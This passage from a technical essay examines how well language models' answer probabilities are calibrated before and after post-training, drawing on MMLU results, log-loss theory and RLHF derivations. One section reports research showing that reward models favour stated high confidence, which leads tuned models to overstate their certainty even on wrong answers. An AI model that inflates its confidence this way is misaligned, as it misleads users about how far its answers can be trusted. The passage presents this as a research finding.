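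The prompt shows no other options, so the model can't get its probability by comparing options. A base model can apparently judge an answer in isolation to some extent, which makes the failure with "none of the above" more puzzling. If a model gives three options a 5%, 10% and 5% chance of being true, and at most one can be true, then "none of the above" should get 80%. Perhaps the models can make each of these judgements separately but can't combine them while predicting a single token.

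The true/false test is easier in one respect, though, because half of the proposed answers are true by design, so a model that always gave 50% would be calibrated. In an ordinary four-option question, only a quarter of the options are true, and the wrong ones include whichever is most tempting. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to this, asking six newer base models about each of the four options of MMLU questions in turn and using the probability of "true" as the model's confidence in that option. The table compares the results with those of a guesser that gives every option 25%.

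| Base model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 |
| 25% on every option | 0 | 0.188 |

(The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Llama comes from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba and Gemma from Google.)

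Three models have a low ECE here, lower than they have with lettered options. But the smaller Gemma model's Brier score is the same as the guesser's, so its probabilities hardly distinguish true options from false ones. The larger Gemma model does only slightly better. Of the six models, only Llama 3.1 70B is well calibrated and also separates true options from false ones well. The larger Qwen model separates them to a useful degree, but its probabilities are off by 13 percentage points on average.

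Good calibration on true/false questions is therefore less dependable than Anthropic's result alone suggests. The two studies used different models, prompts and shares of true answers, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

### Preferences for letters and positions

When options are lettered, a model may favour one for its letter or its place in the list. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) tried to separate these causes. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the letters, so that B, for example, could label the first option or the last. This should have kept a preference for a position from appearing as a preference for a letter, but the bias hardly changed. In another, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option, which reduced the bias notably in most cases.

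They concluded that a preference for certain letters is one of the main causes. The effect of position varied between models and tasks. Two Llama 2 models were exceptions to the overall pattern, as removing the letters slightly increased their bias on MMLU but reduced it on a test of common sense. The letter and position effects may have partly cancelled out in those models.

Such a preference distorts the probabilities even when it doesn't change the answer. Suppose that a model has no idea which of two options is right and should give each of them 50%. If a liking for the letter A adds 0.5 to that letter's logit, A gets

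$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.62$$

and the other option gets 0.38.

A calibration curve that pools all the letters can hide this, just as it can hide opposite errors on history and law questions. A separate curve for each letter would show the problem. Kadavath and colleagues drew one for D, as a baseline for the "none of the above" experiment, but it gives little information about the other three letters.

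### The pretrained GPT-4 curve

In March 2023 OpenAI published a calibration plot for the pretrained version of GPT-4. The plot treats the probability the model gave to each of a question's four options as a forecast. OpenAI described the model as "highly calibrated". A second plot shows that post-training made calibration much worse on the same questions.

The plot extended the finding to a more accurate model from another company. GPT-4 answered about twice as many MMLU questions correctly as GPT-3. Anthropic's comparison of BIG-Bench tasks had shown that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration, so a model that is right most of the time could easily have been overconfident on the rest.

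OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU but didn't say which subset, how many questions it contained or how it was chosen. It also didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training data. An accurate model tends to give one option a probability near 1 and the other three probabilities near 0, so the middle of the calibration curve is probably based on far fewer forecasts than the ends. Some of the agreement there might be due to chance.

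The results also can't be compared with Anthropic's results on its main test, BIG-Bench. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

### Newer base models

Most later evidence comes from open-weight models. Newer base models are still fairly well calibrated when the options are lettered. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report ECEs from about 0.04 to 0.10 on MMLU. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), which covers base and instruction-tuned models, found that option probabilities were highly calibrated for most of them on its main question set. Calibration on MMLU was lower but still substantial. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) plots open models on MMLU as OpenAI did, treating every option as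 a forecast, and shows that models become overconfident with instruction tuning.

Size seems to matter less than it did in 2022. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested three pairs of base models with lettered options, and the larger model had a slightly lower ECE in two pairs and a clearly higher one in the third. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that calibration didn't depend significantly on size in base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

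That study also shows that a model can be calibrated without lettered options. The models answered open questions in their own words, and the researchers treated answers with the same meaning, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", as one answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. This is compatible with what Kadavath and colleagues say about the need for visible options, because grouping answers by meaning also removes the competition between wordings of the same answer.

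The question format might also explain the disagreement about model size. To answer a lettered question, a model has to match its answer to a letter, and small models may be bad at this. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that the three smaller versions of GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on MMLU. Open questions don't require this step, so they may better reveal calibration that small models already have. But newer small models were also trained differently from Anthropic's, which could explain the disagreement instead, and no one has tested the two explanations against each other.

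*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models were calibrated on open-ended mathematics questions when they had to answer at once, but systematically underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning first. With written reasoning, their answers were right more often than their probabilities implied.

Base models can still be badly calibrated on written answers when the answers aren't grouped by meaning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had models sort user requests by purpose and write out the category, and took the probability of the written text as the model's confidence. On 500 requests, the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had ECEs of 0.173, 0.220 and 0.396. Llama 3.1 8B is also one of the six models with an ECE of 0.10 or less on lettered MMLU questions. The two tests compute the ECE differently,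 but the gap is so large that it is hard to call a base model calibrated without naming the answer format.

Outside researchers can't run these tests on a closed model such as GPT-4. A calibration curve requires the letter probabilities of the model before post-training, and OpenAI hasn't made that version public. Curves for the base versions of newer closed models would also have to come from the developer or someone it gives access to.

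## Why training on text can produce calibrated answers

Training a base model means lowering its log loss on text. Training never compares the model's confidence with its score on an exam, so any calibration on MMLU is a by-product. There is a short argument that lowering log loss should produce calibration, but it applies only to text like the training text, and some of the steps needed to extend it to a benchmark are still conjecture.

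### What log loss rewards

Suppose that the training text contains many quizzes that look alike to the model, and that the letter after "Answer:" is B in 70% of them. The model gives B the same probability $q$ each time. If we treat all other continuations as a single alternative with probability $1-q$, the expected loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q).$$

| Probability given to B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
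|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss in nats | 0.693 | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.639 | 0.765 | 1.389 |

A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural. The loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where its slope, $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, is zero. An exam score would be the same for every $q$ above 0.5, because the model would always answer B. Log loss also depends on the exact value of $q$. Raising $q$ from 0.7 to 0.99 adds far more loss in the 30% of cases where B is wrong than it removes in the 70% where B is right.

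The same holds for any true frequency $p$. The lowest loss is at $q = p$, and any other prediction costs an extra

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For small errors this cost grows roughly with the square of the error. If a model gives 70% where the true frequency is 60%, it loses 0.023 nats per prediction, but if it gives 61%, it loses only 0.0002. Log loss therefore puts a lot of pressure on large calibration errors and almost none on the last percentage point.

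A model can give an answer a probability of 70% even when the documents all agree on the correct answer. Nearly every quiz question has a single answer in its key, and a model that could work out every answer would give each one a probability close to 1. When a model can't work out the answer, the 70% is how often such an answer is correct across different questions that the model can't tell apart.

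### No easy improvement left

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss on all text. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, showed that calibration requires much less than that. They consider forecasts of a yes-or-no event and ask whether one could lower the loss by relabelling the forecasts, for example by replacing every 0.9 with 0.7. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling lowers its expected loss. (This holds for log loss and for any other proper scoring rule whose best forecast is unique.)

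If the event happens in 70% of the cases with a forecast of 0.7, no other single number gives a lower loss for those cases. If it happens in only 60% of them, replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss.

A forecaster can pass this test and still forecast poorly. Model C, which gave every answer a probability of 64%, can't improve by relabelling its one forecast. It would need better resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the answers that are more likely to be correct, and relabelling can't add that.

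Minimising log loss doesn't always leave a model in this state, because some models can't carry out the relabelling. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. Half of the cases are negative, with values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, with values spread evenly from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the two kinds are equally common, so the right forecast is 0.5. But the fitted curve rises steadily across that range, so its forecasts are too low below 0 and too high above 0. Logistic regression could instead forecast 0.5 for every case, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the loss would be higher.

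Błasiok and colleagues argue that a large neural network could perform any simple relabelling with a few extra layers, so if one would lower the loss, further training should find it. They prove that, for smooth relabelling functions, the possible reduction in loss bounds the calibration error and vice versa. The claim that state-of-the-art networks have no such reductions left is a heuristic belief rather than a theorem.

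For calibration, the reductions in loss that matter are those on new text. The overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied had also been trained with log loss, but on datasets small enough for such networks to fit almost perfectly. A classifier that is always right on its training images lowers its training loss by giving probabilities near 1. Language models train on so much text, often seeing each document only once, that their loss on the training text is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

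Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simpler argument for a weaker kind of calibration. Let $A$ be the set of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Multiply those probabilities by a factor $s$ and rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. At $s = 1$ the slope of the expected loss is

$$\hat{p}(A) - p(A),$$

the total probability the model gives to the set minus the share of real text that falls in it. If the model gives the set too much, a slightly smaller $s$ lowers the loss. Training should therefore bring the two numbers together in any model that can approximate this rescaling. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gives every text the same probability meets this condition too.

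*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also provides direct evidence that models are calibrated on ordinary text. The researchers tested the Pythia models, eight base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They cut off passages of held-out text at random positions and compared each model's most likely next token with the real one. The ECE was below 0.1 at every size. In versions of the 1.4-billion-parameter model saved during training, accuracy and calibration both improved quickly at first, then the ECE stayed low while accuracy kept rising. This fits the relabelling argument, since a model can label its forecasts correctly long before the forecasts are good.

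The argument supports only the claim that a model with no easy improvement left is calibrated on average over text like its training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves that a calibrated model must still generate false statements about certain arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors. The rate of these false statements is close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that text. For example, a model that can't work out a person's birthday gets the lowest log loss by spreading its probability over the dates, and a date drawn from that spread is nearly always wrong.

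The guarantee also assumes that the preceding text is real. When a model writes at length, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and small errors accumulate. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) measured this effect in base models with up to about 70 billion parameters in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. In a calibrated model, the average uncertainty per token during writing should match the log loss on human text. They found that the uncertainty rose above the loss, and the gap widened as the text got longer. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap grew at about the same rate in large models as in small ones. A lettered question avoids this problem because the model predicts only one token after a prompt that people wrote.

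### From training text to a benchmark

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states that calibration on a task depends on the training data representing that task. For an exam, this condition places requirements on the questions, the answer keys and the model.

Training on text gives us reason to expect calibration only on questions that resemble those in the training text, in layout as well as content. MMLU probably meets this requirement, since its questions came from free online sources. Solved examples make a prompt look more like a worksheet, which may be why they improved calibration in Anthropic's tests. TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, might not meet the requirement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, treats it as outside the theory's scope, so poor calibration there would not be surprising. Anthropic's largest model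 was still calibrated on it when the answer options were labeled with letters.

For a model to be calibrated on a benchmark, the answer keys in its training text have to be mostly correct, or at least agree with the benchmark's key. If 10% of them list a random wrong letter, a model that can always work out the right option should still give it a probability of only 90%, because the keys list it that often. On a benchmark with a flawless key, the model would be right every time but underconfident by 10 percentage points. If most keys instead repeat the same misconception, the model learns to give the wrong letter a high probability and will be overconfident. Kalai and colleagues note that base models can reproduce factual errors from their training text.

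The model also has to tell hard questions from easy ones. A model that can't might give every top answer 70%, because it gets 70% of the quiz questions in its training text right. It would be calibrated on that text, but on a harder benchmark where it gets 40% right, its probabilities would be 30 points too high.

A model can lower its log loss by learning to distinguish history questions from law questions. In the earlier example, a model gave 70% to equal numbers of history and law answers, but 90% of the history answers and 50% of the law answers were correct. Using those percentages instead would reduce its loss by an average of 0.10 nats per question. A model that can recognise a law question should learn to do this during training, and it will then be calibrated on each subject as well as on the mixture. Nakkiran and colleagues outline a general version of this result. They expect a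 model to be calibrated on several test sets at once if it can easily recognise which set a question belongs to and also meets the condition on its own answers described in the next section.

Exam answers are a tiny part of the training text, however. Correcting a 10-point error on them would hardly change the average loss, so training could leave it in place. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their argument requires that no easy improvements remain on the kind of question in each test, not just on text overall. They find this plausible if that kind of question makes up a reasonably large part of the training text, but how large it has to be is unknown.

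Results on MMLU suggest that calibration can carry over to questions a model lacks the knowledge to answer. Zhu and colleagues found that all the Pythia models scored only slightly better than guessing, yet the ECE fell steadily as the models got larger. The larger models gave their answers lower probabilities, which were closer to how often those answers were right.

### Calibration over meanings

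For open questions, Nakkiran and colleagues measure calibration by sampling. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" 50 times at temperature 1. It writes "Paris", "It's Paris" or something equivalent 35 times and names other cities 15 times. Its answer counts as Paris, with a confidence of 35/50, or 70%. The researchers then compare this confidence with how often the most common answer is correct across questions.

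Log loss could also produce this kind of calibration. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could lower its loss by making every wording of its most common answer less likely. In the theory, this change multiplies the probability of each such wording by $e^{\tau}$ and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Lowering the confidence from 70% to 60% requires a $\tau$ of about −0.44 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no change of this kind, with $\tau$ depending only on the confidence, lowers its loss.

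But a language model can't apply the change to a whole answer at once, because it produces one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities of possible first tokens, such as "Paris", "It's" or "The". The right adjustment depends on how likely the finished answer is to mean Paris, so the network has to represent that likelihood before the answer is written. A second theorem shows that if these likelihoods are available at each step, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment.

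The theory's main claim is therefore that a base model should be calibrated over meanings when it can easily predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It doesn't have to predict which answer is correct. This condition is easy to meet with lettered options, because the answer is a single token and the network computes its probability directly.

Calibration is provably equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but the argument assumes that pretraining removes every easy improvement. It further assumes that the model easily learns any improvement a small addition could make, which has only partial support.

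### Three predictions and their tests

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer at once. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with something other than log loss, or when a model reasons at length before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Llama and other models. The questions came from four sets:

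- GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level mathematics
- TriviaQA, which has trivia questions
- SimpleQA, which has factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models

The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each set. They put five solved examples in every prompt and sampled 50 answers per question. The examples showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with written reasoning before the answer. The researchers grouped the short and reasoned mathematical answers by simple text matching. For the rest, they used another language model to extract the core answer and, on the factual questions, to judge which answers meant the same. They scored calibration with a version of the ECE that smooths over nearby confidence levels instead of using bins.

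Base models that answer immediately are well calibrated, whether large or small, which confirms the first prediction. On OpenMathInstruct-2, for instance, the base versions of Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031. Calibration error also showed no correlation with accuracy. The good calibration is hard to explain by the models simply knowing the answers, since it also holds on SimpleQA.

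The clearest comparison of the effects of later training uses the base model Mistral 7B and two models derived from it. One had supervised instruction tuning, which continues log-loss training on example responses. The other had the same tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the response that raters preferred in each pair. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches the theory, because DPO's loss is not a proper scoring rule.

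That result comes from only one family of models, though, and Zhu and colleagues found that instruction tuning made calibration worse in LLaMA 7B. The theory is consistent with both results. Supervised tuning rewards calibration to the new example responses, and whether that carries over to an exam depends on how well those responses represent the exam. But the theory doesn't predict how a particular tuning set will affect calibration.

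As expected, the same three Qwen3 base models were poorly calibrated on OpenMathInstruct-2 when they reasoned before answering, with calibration errors between 0.20 and 0.23. On a hard problem, a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the steps, so it doesn't meet the condition for calibration.

The theory doesn't explain why the base models became underconfident rather than overconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always correct, but many samples gave other answers. If 30 samples agree on the right answer and the other 20 scatter, the confidence is 60%, far below the accuracy of the most common answer. The drift that Cao and colleagues measured may contribute. If a model's writing becomes too random as it gets longer, long solutions will go wrong in many different ways, and the final answers will be too spread out.

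Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, using five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each of the three answer styles, they trained a small add-on on GSM8K to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, immediately from the question. Where the add-on's predictions were close to the model's actual distribution of answers, the model was well calibrated.

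That makes 15 cases, and the five with written reasoning were among those with both poor predictions and poor calibration. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between reasoning and answering immediately, and other features of long answers could also explain that difference. The 0.5-billion-parameter model is more informative. When it answered in full sentences without reasoning, its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, as the theory implies, though this is a single case.

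The experiments are more useful as a survey of where calibration holds than as a test of the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues say that versions of all three predictions had appeared in earlier work, so the theory partly explains patterns that researchers already knew about.

### Imitating people who are badly calibrated

Commenters on LessWrong asked why a base model isn't overconfident, given that it learns to imitate what people write and people tend to be overconfident. They were responding to a post by dynomight (2023), *Are language models good at making predictions?*, which tested the probabilities that GPT-4 wrote down for 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events to which GPT-4 gave an 80% probability happened only about 60–75% of the time.

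In the comments, dynomight suggested that log loss leads to calibrated tokens, which lead to calibrated percentages. Sune objected that a percentage is a token too. If the model imitates the percentages in its training text, its own percentages will be calibrated only if the people who wrote that text were calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely. justinpombrio added that if people always rounded to the nearest 10%, a good imitator would also round.

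Both objections are right about percentages that a model writes down, but OpenAI's curve for the pretrained GPT-4 uses the probabilities of the letters A to D, which never appear in the text. Written percentages and letter probabilities can differ in how well calibrated they are, even in a single model. Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 forum posts in which someone answers a quiz question and adds "I'm 90% sure", and that 700 of the answers are right. A model that predicts these posts well will put nearly all its probability on "90" after "I'm", even though that figure is 20 points too high. If the same model is given a quiz question followed by "Answer:", it has to predict a letter from an answer key. That text doesn't include anyone's confidence in the answer, so the model has no overconfidence to copy.

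Variation in people's answers wouldn't be enough to produce calibration. If the training text contained students' answers but no keys, and 70% of the students chose the right letter on every question, a model that imitated them perfectly would give that letter a probability of 70% each time. Its top answer would always be correct, so it would be underconfident by 30 points. If 70% of the students instead shared a misconception on every question, its top answer would always be wrong. Calibration against the benchmark's key depends on the answers in the training text being mostly correct, and on the model being uncertain because it can't work them out.

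Sune similarly suggested in a comment that, instead of asking the model for a percentage, we could have it continue a story about the situation many times and count how often the event occurs. Sune expected this to be well calibrated if the details in the prompt were representative and the stories in the training text weren't biased towards certain endings. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence in much the same way, by sampling 50 answers.

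dynomight's own results can't show how well a base model's written percentages are calibrated, because the GPT-4 in that test had already been through post-training.

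## What post-training does to answer probabilities

GPT-4's calibration curve on MMLU lay close to the diagonal before post-training but not afterwards, and OpenAI's caption says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of professional and academic exams was about the same before and after post-training. If the same is true of MMLU, post-training changed how much probability GPT-4 put on its answers much more than it changed the answers themselves.

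### One temperature for three tests

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in Anthropic's models. Models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless assistants looked very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three evaluations.

Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose that a base model gives four options 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and that post-training multiplies every logit by 2.5. This raises each probability to the power 2.5 before renormalising, so the first option now gets

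$$\frac{0.6^{2.5}}{0.6^{2.5} + 0.2^{2.5} + 0.1^{2.5} + 0.1^{2.5}} = \frac{0.279}{0.303} = 0.92.$$

Suppose a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and post-training multiplies its logits by 2.5. The first option rises to 0.92, and the others fall to 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. If the base model was calibrated, options it gives a probability of 0.6 are right 60% of the time, so the new model is overconfident in them by 32 percentage points. Dividing the new model's logits by 2.5 restores the original probabilities exactly. At temperature 1, the new model is therefore the same as the base model at temperature 0.4. Kadavath and colleagues mention an earlier result consistent with this, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias.

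However, a repaired curve doesn't prove that post-training only multiplied the logits by a constant. A single temperature also repaired the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied, which had no earlier calibrated version. After the repair, confidence matches accuracy on average at each level, but individual questions may not have their old probabilities back. The evidence for simple scaling is stronger because one temperature worked on all three tests than it would be if each had needed its own. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can fix.

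### Six models before and after

Assistants normally receive questions in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's text and the assistant's. Poor calibration could come from this unfamiliar layout instead of from post-training. To separate the two effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six models on MMLU in three ways: the base version with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template.

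| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
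| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 68.1% | 72.9% |

Most of the increase in ECE comes from the training itself, since it appears even when the prompt stays the same. The template adds about 0.03 on average. The total increase varies widely between models: it is 0.05 for the larger Llama model and 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, although both answer more questions correctly after post-training.

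Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but their reported numbers fit only if they scored just the top answer. With its chat template, Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416 and gets 42% of the questions wrong. If it put all its probability on one option every time, its Brier score over top answers alone would be 0.42, which matches the paper. Over all four options, the score would be 0.42 × 2/4 = 0.21, because on each wrong question the model would be off by 1 on two of the four options, the one it chose and the right one. The same check gives an ECE of 0.42 for top answers and 0.21 for all options. The table is therefore best compared with other top-answer results, such as Anthropic's.

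The number of questions also seems to be small. Of the 18 accuracies the paper reports for these tests, 15 are multiples of 1/285 to the printed precision, as they would be with five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of a few hundredths. Some of the base models' calibration errors may therefore be little more than chance, but most of the increases after tuning are far too large to be explained by chance. The template's effect is small enough to be doubtful in any one model, but it has the same direction in all six.

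### Whose answer it is, and what the model says about it

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked tuned models how confident they were in a given answer. They put the answer in the user's message in one version of the prompt and in the assistant's message in the other, as if the model had given it. They measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", by a percentage the model wrote, and by a phrase it chose from a scale between "very low" and "very high".

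Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's message than when it appeared in the user's. The average difference was 16 percentage points for "true", 18 for written percentages and 27 for phrases. The ECE was also higher. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 135% and 243% across the three methods when the user gave the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the assistant did. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, showed the same tendency.

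The researchers call this an ownership bias and suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated. But they placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, including options the model would never have picked, so the effect doesn't require the model to have reached the answer itself. A simpler possibility is that the model has learned from its tuning conversations, where the assistant's answers are nearly always good, to rate an answer in that position as more likely to be right. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a user can reduce the overconfidence by pasting the model's answer into a new message and asking about it there.

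Post-training also made the written percentages less well calibrated. Their ECE averaged 0.39 across the base versions of the six models and 0.61 across the tuned versions with a chat template. For the phrases, it rose from 0.34 to 0.50. This is a harsh test because three quarters of the answers the model rates are wrong, so a model that wrote "100%" every time would have an ECE of 0.75. The smaller Gemma model is close to that, at 0.71.

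A tuned model's stated percentages can be better calibrated than its own token probabilities and still worse than the percentages its base model would have written, so this result is compatible with earlier work that seems to contradict it. Tian and colleagues found in 2023, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues note, that tuned models' stated confidence is better calibrated than their token probabilities. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three tuned models on five question sets, and stated confidence had the lower ECE in 13 of the 15 cases. In their tests a model rated only the answer it had given, which is right much more often than a randomly chosen option.

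### Rewards for sounding sure

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked to the reward model, the second model in RLHF, which scores outputs, for the reason human feedback would make a model overstate its confidence. They took pairs of responses in which one is known to be better and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to each response.

When two copies of a response differed only in their stated confidence, the reward model ArmoRM rated the more confident copy higher for 97% of good responses, which is reasonable, but also for 87% of poor ones, where low confidence would have been more accurate. When it compared a good response with a poor one and neither stated a confidence, it ranked the poor one higher only 8% of the time. This rose to 59% when the poor response stated high confidence and the good one stated low confidence. A second model, which had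 been trained with DPO and can serve as a reward model, had a much weaker form of the same bias. It preferred the more confident copy about 60% of the time for both good and poor responses.

A language model trained against such scores gets a higher reward for stating high confidence, whether or not its answers are right. Leng and colleagues tested models on common-sense questions before and after this kind of training. The models stated a range of confidence levels before it, and mostly levels near the top of the scale afterward.

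That comparison can't show that the reward model was responsible, since the training changed other things as well. In a further experiment that comes closer to showing this, the researchers retrained the reward model to score good responses higher when they were paired with high confidence, and poor responses higher when they were paired with low confidence. On grade-school mathematics, a Llama 3 model trained with the corrected scores had an ECE 6.4 points lower and accuracy 2.7 points higher than one trained with the usual scores.

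All of this concerns confidence that a model puts into words. The answer-token probabilities in OpenAI's plot can rise even if no response mentions confidence, because pretraining adjusts probabilities to predict text, while reinforcement learning adjusts them to increase reward.

### From forecast to policy

In reinforcement learning, a model draws an output from its own probabilities and receives a reward for it. Its distribution over outputs is called its policy, written $\pi$. Developers usually want high rewards without moving too far from the model they started with, $\pi_0$, so a common objective subtracts a penalty for the distance between the two:

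$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, the second sum is the KL divergence from the previous section, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. If we put this into the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and leave

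$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is another KL divergence, which is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. This optimum multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 for the correct letter and 0 for any other, and the model can't tell the questions in some group apart. The first option is right in 60% of them, the second in 20%, and the third and fourth in 10% each. A calibrated base model gives the options exactly these probabilities, which are also their expected rewards. The best policy therefore gives an option with base probability $p_i$ a probability proportional to $p_i e^{p_i/\beta}$.

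| Strength of the penalty, β | First option | Second option | Third and fourth options, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

Without any penalty, the first option would get all the probability, because it earns the reward in 60% of cases and the second option earns it in only 20%. Similarly, a student who is 60% sure of an answer does best to write it every time if the exam doesn't punish mistakes, so doing this doesn't show that the student is certain.

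If the first option is correct on 60% of similar questions, the model minimizes its expected log loss by giving that option a probability of 0.6. Under a reward for correct answers, 0.92 gives a higher expected reward than 0.6. The probability is then part of a rule for choosing an output rather than a forecast of how often the option is right. It is still the rate at which the model will write that letter at temperature 1, but such a reward gives us no reason to expect the letter to be correct at the same rate.

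The table also illustrates what Xiao and colleagues (2025) call preference collapse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: optimising for human preferences leads a model to neglect alternatives that might be correct, which concentrates its probability on one answer. In the last row, an option that is right in a fifth of cases receives almost no probability.

The formula also helps explain Anthropic's temperature. Suppose an output's reward rises with the log of its base probability, $r(y) = c \ln \pi_0(y)$. The best policy is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1 + c/\beta}$. If $c$ is 1.5 times $\beta$, the power is 2.5, as in the earlier example, and a temperature of 2.5 undoes it completely. With the reward for correct answers, no single temperature restores all the base probabilities. At $\beta = 0.2$, restoring the base ratio between the first and second options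 takes a temperature of 2.8, but restoring the ratio between the second and third takes 1.7. A single temperature can still improve the calibration curve a good deal.

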